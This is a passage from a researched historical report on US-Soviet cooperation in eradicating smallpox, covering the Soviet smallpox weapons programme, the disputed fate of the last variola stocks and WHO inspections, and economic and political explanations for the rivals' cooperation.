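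Russian denials have not been consistent. Lev Sandakhchiev, Vector's director, said that his scientists had not worked with live smallpox virus until 1997. Orent points out that Sandakhchiev had earlier told American scientists the laboratory had possessed it since 1994. Both statements can be true if the WHO's samples arrived in 1994 and stayed sealed for three years, as the American virologist Peter Jahrling recalled a Russian colleague explaining. But this does not explain what Malinoski heard in 1991. In his article on the virus stocks, Sandakhchiev wrote that many technical reasons made smallpox a very low priority as a weapon threat. Since he ran Vector, he had an obvious interest in saying so.

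According to Zilinskas, senior Russian officials have maintained since Vladimir Putin became president that the Soviet programme was purely defensive and broke no law. They have not explained why Yeltsin had said otherwise.

There is strong evidence that the Soviet military worked on smallpox as a weapon, and Alibek's account of the 1980s is probably broadly right. However, he is the only source for the size of the stockpile.

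### Zhdanov and the secret council

In 1973, fifteen years after he proposed eradication, Zhdanov took a senior post in the weapons programme when the Soviet leadership made him chairman of the Interagency Science and Technology Council on Molecular Biology and Genetics. His deputy, the plague specialist Igor Domaradskij, called the council the "brains" of the weapons system.

Orent established the connection in 1999. An American publication had named a "Vladimir Zhdanov" as one of the programme's designers, and she wondered whether this was the famous virologist. In *Return to Obolensk* (Powell's Books), an extract from her book on plague, she describes finding a "V. Zhdanov" in a translation of Domaradskij's privately published memoir. She then wrote to Domaradskij, who confirmed that this was the virologist. The identification comes from one witness, though he was well placed to know and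 had little reason to invent it.

Zhdanov's widow, the virologist Alissa Boukrinskaia, told Orent that she had not known of any such work and that her husband spoke passionately against biological weapons. Domaradskij did not believe her, because he remembered discussing it with Zhdanov at the table in front of their wives. Orent reported both accounts in The American Prospect.

By 1975 Zhdanov had lost the post. Domaradskij said that Zhdanov was forced out, but not for lack of enthusiasm. He also said that in two years of working with Zhdanov he never heard him mention smallpox as a weapon. This is the best evidence on the point, but it is limited because Domaradskij worked on bacteria and the programme kept its scientists from learning about one another's projects. He and Zhdanov preferred to think that they were creating "strains, not weapons".

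Orent overstates Zhdanov's role when she calls him perhaps the principal initiator of Soviet biological weapons research. He was fourteen when the programme began. The Zagorsk institute was working on smallpox before he joined the council, and the Central Committee approved the programme's major expansion two years before his appointment. If Zilinskas is right, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov did much more than Zhdanov to bring about that expansion.

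Orent also asked whether Zhdanov had proposed eradication in order to leave the rest of the world without immunity. Alibek, who never met Zhdanov, did not think this was his main purpose, but said that a good scientist would have known eradication "would play a role in future wars". The dates make a deliberate plan unlikely. Zhdanov had been writing about ridding countries of diseases since 1952, and he made his proposal before the Zagorsk institute, by Alibek's own account, started developing smallpox weapons. He had also left the health ministry by the time the WHO's campaign became serious. Zhdanov took part in both eradication and weapons work, but at different times and in different jobs.

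### Why did the joint campaign survive?

The weapons programme did not disrupt eradication, partly because the Soviet government kept it secret for long enough. Western governments had known for decades that the Soviet Union was interested in biological weapons. In 1938 its defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that it was prepared to use them if an enemy did so first. In 1945 American forces captured German intelligence officers who had questioned Soviet prisoners about the subject. But the United States had its own programme until 1969, so it had little reason to treat a Soviet one as a scandal. After 1972 Western intelligence suspected that the Soviet programme was continuing but could not prove it.

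The first serious leak came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The National Security Archive traces the first press report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that October. Smallpox had been gone for two years by then, so although the United States and the Soviet Union argued about Sverdlovsk throughout the 1980s, the dispute could not damage the eradication campaign.

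Nobody knows what would have happened if the Americans had learned of the Soviet smallpox weapons work in, say, 1973. The campaign did withstand some hostility over biological weapons. From 1949, the Soviet government falsely accused the United States of using them around the world, and it continued to do so during the joint work on smallpox. However, a false accusation from a partner is easier to overlook than proof that the partner is making a weapon from the disease both countries are trying to eradicate.

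The campaign also gave the WHO no reason to enter a Soviet military site. The Soviet Union could supply vaccine and examine specimens without revealing anything about Zagorsk or Vozrozhdeniye Island.

Later events suggest that a smallpox campaign dependent on inspecting Soviet military biological facilities in the 1970s would probably never have begun. In September 1992, after the Cold War had ended and Yeltsin had admitted that the weapons programme existed, Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological facilities. From 1993 to 1996 its negotiators blocked agreement on how the visits would work, and the talks ended without result. Russia did let foreigners into former Biopreparat laboratories, where Western governments were paying for civilian research, but cooperation failed at the military sites.

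The Soviet health ministry, which handled the country's part in smallpox eradication, also had links to the weapons programme. Smirnov was minister of health from 1947 to 1952, before he took charge of the military programme. Burgasov helped lead the country's defences against biological attack and later became a deputy health minister. The ministry had its own facilities in the expanded programme. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a Soviet delegation to a former American weapons laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and afterwards complained that the visit had been superficial.

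Secrecy among colleagues kept the two efforts apart. Zilinskas reports that the new programme was classified more highly than even nuclear weapons, and that very few civilian officials were allowed to know about it. Scientists who worked in it used cover stories, which they called legends. Venediktov and Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet officials who dealt most closely with Henderson, may therefore have known nothing about it. They may also have known something and kept quiet, since neither could have discussed it with an American.

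The political leadership, at least, saw no contradiction between cooperating with the West and building weapons. Zilinskas quotes Leonid Brezhnev as telling the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union needed Western credit and technology for a while but would "continue massive military programs". Smallpox eradication mattered much less than trade or arms control, and there is no sign that anyone in Moscow thought it required giving up a weapon.

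### How eradication made the virus more dangerous

Smallpox had drawbacks as a weapon in the 1960s. Most industrialised countries still vaccinated their people, many adults in poorer countries had survived the disease, health services everywhere knew how to recognise it, and an effective vaccine was cheap.

Eradication removed these protections. Governments stopped routine vaccination because they no longer needed it. Laboratories had less reason to make vaccine, and fewer doctors each year had seen a case. The World Today's *Smallpox* (2011) notes that most people born after 1980 have never been vaccinated and that older people's immunity fades.

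A new outbreak would also be harder to contain than those of the 1970s. The campaign gave almost anyone near a patient a live-virus vaccine, which can kill people with HIV. HIV was spreading unrecognised as the campaign ended. About a quarter of unvaccinated Indian patients died in the 1970s, and that rate is probably a better guide than the historical extreme Orent cites, of up to 75 per cent in populations with no previous experience of smallpox. Even at the lower rate, smallpox would be far more frightening to a population without immunity than it was to one that vaccinated every child.

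The change could also benefit other militaries, and it carried risks for the Soviet Union. The Soviet population would lose its immunity too once vaccination stopped, and a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. Zilinskas makes a similar point about China, which several former weapons scientists named as a likely target. He thinks smallpox would have been a poor choice against China because it could easily have reached neighbouring countries where fewer people were vaccinated.

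Alibek's chronology fits the idea that smallpox became a more attractive weapon as immunity declined. He dated Vector's success in making the virus on an industrial scale to December 1990, ten years after the Assembly declared the disease eradicated. If he was right, the most ambitious part of the smallpox work came when almost no country was still vaccinating. Eradication can explain why the work became more valuable, but it can't explain why the military started it, because smallpox was still widespread then.

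## How have the United States and Russia handled the last virus stocks since 1980?

Since the end of 1983, the only variola virus stocks that governments have acknowledged have been in two collections, one American and one Soviet, later Russian. In 1996 the World Health Assembly decided that both should be destroyed. They still exist, largely because the American and Russian governments came to agree on keeping them.

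### From many laboratories to two

When natural smallpox ended in 1977, laboratories in many countries still had samples of the virus. The Birmingham infections of 1978 showed how dangerous that was. Under pressure from the WHO, laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, as The Independent recounted in 2014. By 1981 only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and South Africa still had the virus. By 1983 only CDC in Atlanta and the Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations had it, the two laboratories that had examined specimens for Henderson's unit. South Africa kept cloned fragments of the virus's DNA until January 2014, when it destroyed them in front of WHO witnesses, according to a 2019 report by the WHO's Director-General.

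In 1994 Russia moved the Moscow collection to Vector, the Siberian laboratory that had belonged to the Soviet weapons programme. The WHO now recognises Vector as the Russian repository.

The WHO had to rely on the other laboratories' assurances that they had no virus left. In June 2014, staff at a US government facility in Maryland found 16 old vials that were labelled as variola or looked as if they might contain it. Six contained live virus. The vials dated from the 1950s, so every search for more than thirty years had missed them. Scientists sequenced the samples, found one previously unknown strain, and destroyed all the material with WHO witnesses present. Asher (2026), *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, describes this 2014 discovery, not a later one.

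### Thirty years of postponement

At first both governments seemed willing to destroy their collections. In 1990 the American health secretary, Louis Sullivan, promised to destroy the American stocks once scientists had sequenced the virus's genome, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Scientists had finished the sequencing by 1994, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly set a date for destroying the stocks.

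| Year | What the World Health Assembly decided |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Destroy both collections on 30 June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Keep them for longer, with no fixed date |
| 2007 | Review the research in 2010; inspect both laboratories every two years |
| 2011 | Destroy them eventually, but set the date later |
| 2014 | No date |
| 2016 | Review whether research still needs live virus, and discuss destruction again in 2019 |
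| 2019 | No date |
| 2024 | Keep them; review the question by 2029 |

By 1999 the American government had changed its mind and opposed destroying the stocks. It had learned a good deal about the Soviet weapons programme and feared that somebody might have virus outside the two authorised collections. Vector's director, Lev Sandakhchiev, also argued against destruction. American suspicion of Russia had therefore helped to bring the two countries into agreement.

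Their opponents were mostly developing countries and campaign groups. The Third World Network, which lobbies for poorer countries, says the dispute sharpened in 2005. In a briefing for delegates, it says governments reacted with "grave concern" that year to American plans to genetically engineer the virus.

In 2011 the United States argued, and Russia agreed, that the world needed more vaccines and drugs in case smallpox returned, possibly as a weapon. According to CPHI Online's *WHO Meeting Decides to Delay Smallpox Demolition*, 27 countries backed the American position, while Iran led an opposition with only seven supporters. Many more governments had agreed in principle to destroy the virus, but few were prepared to oppose the United States and Russia over a date. The World Health Assembly had no way to destroy the stocks without the two countries' consent.

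### The case for keeping the virus

Supporters of keeping the stocks say that scientists need live virus to develop drugs, vaccines and tests. Because nobody has smallpox anymore, researchers cannot test new drugs on patients. They must rely on laboratory experiments with the virus and on animals infected with it or its relatives.

This argument has narrowed. In September 2018 the WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which oversees work at both sites, considered what live virus was still needed for. Most members thought it unnecessary for developing safer vaccines, beyond the studies already approved. They were divided on whether diagnostic tests required it. A majority thought it necessary for developing antiviral drugs, and wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which the US Food and Drug Administration had approved that July.

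The same regulator approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021. In November 2024 the committee still recommended developing more antivirals at both laboratories, partly because resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in a few patients who needed long treatment for mpox, formerly called monkeypox. It also wanted work on rapid tests to continue with as little live virus as possible. These findings are in a WHO progress report to the 2025 Assembly.

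Mpox has strengthened the political case for keeping the virus stocks. When it spread worldwide in 2022, many countries used vaccines and drugs developed against smallpox. At the 2024 Assembly, member states noted these benefits and said they should be accessible to all. However, past benefits do not show that future research needs live variola virus rather than the mpox virus.

Some American scientists outside the government also support keeping the virus stocks. A National Academies panel found in 2024 that the United States might not have enough tests, vaccines and treatments to contain an outbreak, according to CIDRAP's *National Academies report says US not ready for intentional, accidental smallpox outbreak*.

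### The case for destroying it

Opponents of keeping the stocks worry about an accident, a theft or a government misusing its collection. Most people alive today have no immunity, so an escape could do far more harm than the one in Birmingham. Asher reports that a 2010 review for the WHO found no essential public health purpose for the stocks. Scientists can make smallpox vaccine without variola virus because the vaccine contains a different, milder virus.

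Donald Henderson, who had spent eleven years working to keep Washington and Moscow behind the eradication campaign, disagreed with both and also wanted the stocks destroyed. "Let's destroy the virus and be done with it," he told The Independent before the 2014 Assembly.

The forgotten vials in Maryland supported arguments both for keeping the known virus stocks and for destroying them. If other samples are lost or hidden, destroying the two known collections would not end the danger, and countries would still need drugs and vaccines. But keeping the collections does not help find hidden samples, and it helps with an outbreak only if research on drugs and vaccines requires live virus.

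Synthetic biology has complicated the matter further. In 2015 an expert group warned the WHO that its techniques were increasing the risk of smallpox returning. In 2016 the advisory committee learned that a team led by David Evans of the University of Alberta had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of manufactured DNA. Destroying the smallpox virus may therefore no longer be permanent, but this also means that scientists could remake it if they ever had a compelling need for it.

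The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, wrongly argues in its commentary on the 2024 debate that nobody could synthesise the virus if governments had destroyed it in 1996 "as originally mandated", because nobody had sequenced it by then. The 1996 decision was to destroy the virus in 1999, and American and Russian scientists had already sequenced it. Destroying the stocks on schedule would have removed two sources of live virus, but the genetic sequence needed to make more would have survived.

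### What the inspectors check

The Assembly's 2007 resolution calls for the WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years and publish the results after removing sensitive details. The WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists eight visits to CDC and seven to Vector since 2009, often more than two years apart. The WHO did not inspect Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic and the first twenty months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, but it resumed visits while the war continued.

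A WHO inspection team visited CDC in Atlanta for five days in May 2017 (WHO, 2018). It spent one day examining the high-containment laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and an isolation hospital for staff who might become infected. Only two inspectors could enter the long-term store. The team also reviewed logbooks, training records, risk assessments and safety procedures.

Two people from Vector came as observers, though they could not attend the inspectors' private discussions or the presentation of results. The WHO wanted the laboratories to learn from each other and to see that it treated them equally. The arrangement also gives each government a rare look inside the other's repository.

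Inspectors grade each problem from priority 1, where an improvement is advisable, to priority 3, where the laboratory must act immediately. They found no priority 3 problems in 2017. One priority 2 finding was that trainers had not always signed training records, though trainees had. The inspectors also asked for proof that fumigation worked in the isolation hospital's patient rooms but did not receive it. CDC had 30 days to send a plan to address the findings.

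The WHO schedules these visits for when a laboratory is shut down for maintenance, so that inspectors can enter areas that are hard to reach while people are handling live virus. But this means the inspectors do not see anyone at work. In 2017 they watched archived video of one transfer of material instead. The WHO also stated that it took no responsibility for safety, which remained with CDC.

A more basic limitation is that the inspectors visit only the two laboratories that governments have declared. They can report that Vector stores its authorised collection safely, but not whether Russia has the virus anywhere else. American intelligence agencies think it probably does, according to Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025), a repost of a New York Times article. An inspection of Atlanta also could not reassure a Russian official who suspected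 the United States of keeping undeclared stocks.

### Who approves the research

Scientists at either laboratory need the WHO's permission to work with live virus. The advisory committee, which dates from 1999, reviews their proposals, and WHO staff approve or refuse them. In 2018 WHO staff approved all ten ongoing projects the committee had assessed. The programme for 2020 to 2023 gave the two laboratories similar work. WHO slides show CDC sequencing 40 samples and Vector sequencing 50 of its remaining 88.

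The rules prohibit genetic engineering of variola virus and any attempt to make live virus from DNA. No other laboratory may hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome, a limit that the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* already described in 1999, the year the committee began. But these rules are recommendations, which the WHO hopes governments will write into their own laws. The system depends on the laboratories reporting their work honestly.

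The two countries have sometimes reported embarrassing facts. In 2021, one of the CDC's freezers for its smallpox collection was broken for four months. Users of FluTrackers, a disease-tracking forum, drew attention to the failure by copying a passage from a WHO committee report.

### The American withdrawal from the WHO

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO, and a week later the government told CDC to stop all collaboration with it. The withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. The US health department's fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* states that the government has ended its funding and its official participation in WHO committees and technical groups. The fact sheet makes no exception for smallpox.

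Health experts had feared that inspections of the American collection would end. Thomas Frieden, a former CDC director, also warned that the United States would lose its ability to inspect the Russian one. "If we want to inspect the Russian lab," he said, "we need to be part of W.H.O." David Evans, who had twice inspected CDC's laboratory, was less worried about a leak. He thought the arrangement was valuable mainly because it "keeps people talking to each other" and lowers suspicion.

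WHO has continued its inspections so far. It visited Vector from 3 to 8 November 2025 and CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026, three months after the United States withdrew from the organization. WHO (2026) reported "sustained compliance" with international standards at CDC and nothing that needed immediate correction. It asked CDC for a plan to address the remaining points, as it had when the United States was a member.

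This is good evidence that the American government still sees some value in letting inspectors in. The United States' departure from the WHO may change less than it seems to, since the WHO could never have forced CDC to admit inspectors. But WHO members had asked for the inspections, and now that the United States has left, a future administration could more easily refuse the next one.

It is less clear whether the United States still reports on its research. The CDC used to report regularly to the WHO's advisory committee on its collection and projects. The committee still exists, with a British defence scientist as its chair, but the latest meeting report on its web page, *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, is from November 2024, before Trump's order. If the CDC has stopped reporting, other governments know less about American work on the virus than they did, even though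 inspections continue. The WHO also has fewer people to run the system, having cut almost 3,000 posts, or 22 per cent of its staff, in the first half of 2025, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization*.

If the two-year schedule holds, Vector's next inspection is due in late 2027. It will be a better test of Frieden's warning than the visit to Atlanta was, because it will show whether CDC sends observers. The Assembly plans to review the future of both collections by 2029, and unless the United States rejoins, Russia will have a vote on both and the United States will have no vote on either.

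## Why were the rivals able to cooperate?

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on smallpox for more than a decade while competing almost everywhere else. Some later writers explain this by self-interest or by the rivalry itself. Manela emphasises mid-level experts whom their leaders mostly left alone, and both governments' faith in science. *Smallpox Eradication*, Nellie Bristol's case study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, adds détente, the easing of East–West tension. Bhattacharya and Campani think historians have paid too much attention to the superpowers and too little to the WHO and the endemic countries. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but the record supports some better than others.

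### Self-interest and the weakest link

Both superpowers had eliminated smallpox at home but were still paying to keep it out, so each would save money once the disease was gone everywhere. In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett examines when such an incentive is enough to make governments act.

Eradication is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, no matter who pays. With many public goods, extra effort by one country can make up for neglect by another. But eradication is a "weakest link" public good. Its success depends on the country that does the least, because a single country with smallpox can reinfect the rest.

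Barrett's model starts with R₀, the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, each patient infects only (1 − p) × R₀ people, and the disease dies out once this number falls below one. A country must therefore immunise at least 1 − 1/R₀ of its people. For polio, R₀ is about 6 and the threshold is about 83 per cent. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as high, which raises the threshold above 91 per cent. Eradication requires every country to reach the threshold, so a high world average is not enough. The formula leaves out tracing and isolating patients, which let health workers stop smallpox in some places with far fewer vaccinations.

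Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, describes four situations that governments might face. If eradication costs more than it is worth, they should settle for control. If it is worth enough, every country will eliminate the disease without waiting for the others. In a coordination game, no country gains by eliminating the disease alone, but each gains by eliminating it once all the others have. Governments then need only a believable assurance that the others will act. In a prisoner's dilemma, the last country with the disease would rather keep it, although the world as a whole would gain from its elimination. This can happen because immunity in neighbouring countries already gives the last country some protection, and because it counts only its own benefits. Someone would have to compel it to act, and the WHO has no power to do so.

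Barrett does not think smallpox was a prisoner's dilemma. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, he values the American savings at about $5 billion, fifty times all the foreign aid for the campaign. The United States would have gained even if it had paid the whole international bill. India stood to save about as much each year as the United States, and eliminating smallpox cost India only about $17 million more than controlling the disease. Barrett concludes that endemic countries had enough reason to eliminate smallpox and failed because they lacked technical and managerial skill.

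Eradication looks like a better investment in hindsight than it did at the time. In 1966 American officials thought routine vaccination cost $20 million a year. By Barrett's method, ending it would have been worth about $670 million, or fourteen times the foreign aid that planners expected to need. That still made eradication worth funding, but only for a government that believed it would work.

Barrett also overstates the endemic countries' incentives, since they needed money and encouragement as well as expertise. Where the mild form of smallpox was common, health ministers had more urgent problems. In 1960 a WHO conference urged endemic countries to run their campaigns at the same time, but Brazil and many African countries declined to begin, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what malaria programmes can learn from smallpox. The study credits the WHO's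 dedicated smallpox funds with persuading governments to do more from 1967.

Self-interest cannot explain the timing either, because both superpowers would have gained just as surely from eradication in 1959. It also does not explain why the campaign was always short of money. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, admits that the campaign "very nearly failed", although in theory no country should have left the work to others. In 2004 he had suggested two reasons. Governments hoped that others would pay, or felt that others should, and the savings were spread so widely within each country that nobody opposed eradication but nobody lobbied hard for it.

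### An example with two countries

An example with invented figures shows when a government should contribute and when it would rather wait. Suppose eradication is worth $100 million to each superpower, and each can contribute $30 million. The table gives the American gain after costs, in millions of dollars, under three assumptions. The Soviet gains are the same with the roles reversed.

| Assumption | Both contribute | Only the US contributes | Only the Soviet Union contributes | Neither contributes |
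|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication needs both contributions | 70 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradication needs both contributions, and giving aid also earns the donor $40 million in other benefits | 110 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Either country can pay the full cost of $60 million alone | 70 | 40 | 100 | 0 |

If eradication needs contributions from both countries, the United States should contribute only if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the Soviet Union will too. If neither contributes, smallpox continues, although each could have been $70 million better off. This is Barrett's coordination game, and the two countries could solve it by each making a reliable promise to contribute.

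The choice changes if giving aid also brings the donor $40 million in other benefits, such as influence in India or fewer infected travellers at the border, even if eradication fails. The United States would then gain $10 million by giving alone and $110 million if both gave, so it should contribute whether or not the Soviet Union does.

If either country can pay for everything, each would prefer the other to do it. The United States gains $100 million if the Soviet Union pays and $70 million if they share the cost, so it has a reason to wait. But if it is sure the Soviet Union will not pay, it should pay the whole $60 million, because a gain of $40 million is better than nothing.

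The superpowers' behaviour combined the last two patterns. The Soviet Union had supplied India with vaccine for years before the United States began working against smallpox, so it was clearly not waiting for an American contribution. The United States started its African programme without asking the Soviet Union to share the cost. But in 1966 both governments tried to limit what they paid through the WHO, as one would expect if each hoped that others would pay more.

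The coordination problem was much more serious among the endemic countries than between the superpowers. Brazil reinfected Peru, and no foreign donor could finish the work in Somalia while its government was hiding cases. Eradication depended on stopping the disease in countries like these. Neither superpower had smallpox to eliminate at home, which made their cooperation easier. The Soviet Union could send vaccine to India, and the United States could send doctors to Nigeria, without either relying much on the other's promises.

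### Who gained more?

The example assumes that each government cares only about its own gain. Realist scholars of international relations argue that rivals also care about relative gains, or who gains more, because a partner that grows stronger may later become more dangerous. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where U is what a deal is worth to a country, V is the country's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the country minds falling behind.

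Suppose that eradication needs both countries' contributions and is worth $300 million to the Soviet Union but only $100 million to the United States. After each pays $30 million, the Soviet Union gains $270 million and the United States gains $70 million. If the United States subtracts k dollars for every dollar by which the Soviet gain exceeds its own, it values the deal at 70 − 200k million dollars. It will refuse if k is above 0.35, even though it would make money. If both countries gained the same amount, it would accept no matter how much it minded falling behind.

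Rough estimates suggest that the United States saved more than twice as much each year from eradication as the Soviet Union did, but there is no sign that Soviet officials objected. A country has more reason to worry about a rival gaining more than it does when the rival can turn those gains into military power, and these savings were tiny compared with either country's military spending. The Soviet Union also had benefits of its own, including fewer smallpox cases arriving from Afghanistan.

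In *A Healthy Dose of Realism* (2020), Frank L. Smith III, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, also explains the campaign through power and national interest. He calls it a "great-power concert" and proposes a similar arrangement between the United States and China against COVID-19. He argues that both would suffer if the disease spread unchecked and that neither could know which would suffer more. The same uncertainty could help rivals cooperate against other shared dangers, because a government that doesn't know which side a deal favours cannot easily refuse it for favouring its rival.

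American officials might have thought very differently about relative gains if they had known about Soviet work on smallpox weapons, since eradication made the virus more useful as a weapon.

### Competitive cooperation

"Competitive cooperation" is a later label for the idea that each superpower contributed partly to outdo the other. Manela, Bristol, and Bhattacharya and Campani do not use it. Manela's closest phrase is "competitive coexistence", which he applies to the superpowers' rivalry over development in poorer countries. The historian Marek Eby, writing about malaria, refers to the "competitive and cooperative sides" of the WHO.

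The idea that Cold War rivalry encouraged cooperation on smallpox is common. Bristol writes that the Cold War first prevented collaboration and then became a "major driver" of it. Manela calls this a paradox. In his account, the superpowers took an interest in poorer countries because they were competing there, and this interest helped produce what he considers perhaps their most successful collaboration.

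Rivalry helps explain why both superpowers gave most of their aid directly to governments they had chosen, but it explains less well how much they gave. Both wanted a smaller budget than the one the Assembly approved in 1966, whereas two governments trying to outdo each other would presumably have competed to offer the WHO more money. Malaria eradication was the American health campaign most closely tied to the rivalry, and American support for it left smallpox eradication short of money for years. The rivalry therefore probably delayed the smallpox campaign before it helped.

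Some American officials may also have been embarrassed to support a Soviet idea, which would have made them cautious rather than eager to do better. According to Science History Institute's *Political Ills*, the State Department told its delegates in 1966 to support a smallpox budget without openly supporting eradication, so that they would not seem to be cooperating with the Soviet Union. The article cites no document for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with President Johnson's public promise a year earlier.

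The same article gives a clearer example of competition helping public health. American parents and doctors showed little interest in the mumps vaccine approved in 1967 until they learned that the Soviet Union had already vaccinated more than a million children. The Science History Institute calls this a small factor in the vaccine's acceptance.

### Experts whom leaders left alone

Manela argues that cooperation worked partly because political leaders lost interest once they had approved it. The programme then depended on officials such as Henderson and Venediktov, who cared more about technical competence than ideology. Leaders also had little reason to interfere, because they could not easily use smallpox vaccine to pressure other governments as Johnson had tried to do with food aid to India.

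Manela's best example is David Sencer, who directed the CDC for most of the campaign. Sencer decided that protecting the health of Americans required him to move staff and money into smallpox eradication in Bangladesh, and few people in Washington questioned this. A programme under closer political supervision would probably have needed formal approval to do the same.

Neither government stopped cooperating on smallpox because of the Vietnam War or the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which supports Manela's argument. If the campaign had been a prominent symbol of good relations, either side might have suspended it in protest.

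But the experts were less independent than this suggests. Venediktov told Henderson that the Soviet side had checked him out, so someone besides the two doctors was paying attention. Both governments had to approve the large contributions, and Henderson relied on both countries' diplomats. Low political interest protected the campaign from disputes, but it also helps explain why Henderson had to keep asking for money.

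Freedom from political control is a better explanation for why the cooperation lasted than for why it began. By 1965 American health officials had wanted to eradicate smallpox for several years, but they could do little until the White House wanted a new health initiative.

### Faith in science

The two governments disagreed about how to organise a society, but they largely agreed on what modern medicine looked like. Manela borrows the term "high modernist" for their shared belief that experts could improve life everywhere by applying science. Johnson appealed to this belief when he called for a struggle "not of man against man, but of man against nature", language that Soviet officials would have found familiar.

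This outlook made practical cooperation easier. American and Soviet specialists could write a vaccine manual together because they agreed on what good vaccine was and how to test it. They also agreed that the same methods should replace local practices everywhere. In Afghanistan the programme tried to stop traditional practitioners from variolation, the practice of deliberately infecting people with material from smallpox scabs. It offered the practitioners vaccine in exchange for their powdered scabs.

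The same confidence could justify coercion. Lawrence Brilliant, who worked on the campaign in India, described leading a team that broke into a tribal leader's house at night and vaccinated him after a violent struggle. The man believed he had a religious duty to refuse. Physical force was unusual, but eradication could tolerate fewer refusals than ordinary health care, because a few unprotected people could keep the disease spreading.

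A shared faith in science probably helped, but it only weakly explains why the superpowers cooperated. Both also believed in dams, factories and modern farming, yet competed over them in poorer countries. Manela concedes that their common outlook "hardly guaranteed cooperation".

### Did détente make it possible?

Bristol writes that the superpowers supported smallpox eradication partly to put détente into practice, and she dates détente from Khrushchev's policy of peaceful coexistence. Historians more often use the term for the period from about 1969 to 1979, when the two governments signed major arms control agreements, but the main decisions on smallpox came before then. The Assembly adopted eradication three years before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war. Johnson made his promise two months after the first American combat troops landed in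 Vietnam.

Better relations cannot explain how the campaign started, but they may have helped it finish, since its last years in Asia and the Horn of Africa fell within détente in the narrower sense. The campaign ended before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so nobody knows whether it would have survived the hostility that followed.

The thaw after Stalin's death in 1953 was more important. The Soviet Union could not propose eradication to the Assembly while boycotting the WHO. Cooperation on smallpox seems to have needed diplomatic contact and a place to meet, but not friendly relations in general.

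### The WHO and the endemic countries

Bhattacharya and Campani object to histories that focus on the Cold War and give little attention to other political changes, especially the end of colonial rule. They note that the first World Health Assembly had already named smallpox a priority in 1948. They also show that governments joined the campaign for their own reasons. Brazil's military rulers, who took power in a 1964 coup, wanted the international recognition that a visible smallpox campaign could bring. Argentina joined the intensified campaign in March 1967 but refused the WHO's initial request to use only freeze-dried vaccine, because its own liquid vaccine was cheaper.

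Miller, Barrett and Henderson estimate in *Control and Eradication* that about 30 countries stopped transmission between the Assembly's vote and the Intensified Programme. Some of these successes owed little to the vote, but they came before the United States made its large contribution. Local people did most of the later work too. Manela reports that the campaign employed more than 150,000 field workers, the vast majority of them from the countries where they worked.

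Smith's view of the WHO is nearly the opposite. He argues that it was too weak to do more than powerful countries told it to, and that the superpowers could have chosen another organisation if it had refused to help. He cites the American AIDS programme of 2003 as an example of a government bypassing the WHO.

The 1966 budget vote, in which poorer countries outvoted both superpowers, is strong evidence against Manela's earlier emphasis on American money and Soviet vaccine. He gave more weight to the endemic countries in an interview with Cuunjieng Aboitiz (2020) for the *Toynbee Coronavirus Series*, saying that the campaign went ahead because of poorer countries' votes and largely against the wishes of richer ones.

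Another organisation would also have struggled to do the WHO's work. The American AIDS programme had one main donor, whereas the smallpox campaign needed the cooperation of two rival donors and dozens of endemic countries, some of which had broken off relations with the United States. Manela adds that the WHO was a "neutral receptacle for the credit", since neither superpower would have wanted the other to get it.

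But the endemic countries could not supply everything the campaign needed. The two explanations are compatible, because poorer countries made smallpox eradication a properly funded WHO programme and the superpowers gave much of the outside help that helped it succeed sooner.

### The polio vaccine trials

The superpowers had cooperated on polio before the United States took up smallpox. By 1955 the United States had an effective polio vaccine, which Jonas Salk had made from killed virus. Albert Sabin of the University of Cincinnati was developing an oral vaccine made from weakened live virus. It was likely to be cheaper and easier to give, but so many Americans had received Salk's vaccine that Sabin could not find enough people in the country for a large trial.

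The Soviet Union had many unvaccinated children and growing polio epidemics. In January 1956 the virologist Mikhail Chumakov visited the United States with two colleagues, whom the American government allowed to travel only by train. He had come mainly to learn about Salk's vaccine, but he got on well with Sabin and invited him to Moscow. The FBI questioned Sabin twice before he went that June.

Sabin then asked the State Department for permission to send Chumakov samples of his virus. The Defense Department warned that the Soviets could turn them into biological weapons, but the State Department approved the shipment.

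Chumakov tested the vaccine on 20,000 children in 1958. The next year he expanded the trials to more than 15 million people, according to the Science History Institute, or 10 million children, according to an opinion article in Newsday. By the end of 1960, another 77 million young people in the Soviet Union and about 23 million people in Eastern Europe had received it. The United States licensed the vaccine in 1962.

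American scientists did not accept the Soviet results easily. Chumakov's trials had no control groups, so he could not compare vaccinated children with similar unvaccinated children. The WHO sent Dorothy Horstmann of Yale University to check the results, and she reported cautiously that the vaccine seemed to be working. When Soviet scientists presented their findings in Washington, some Americans belittled them. A shared faith in science did not prevent distrust, although the Americans also had good scientific reasons to ask about control groups.

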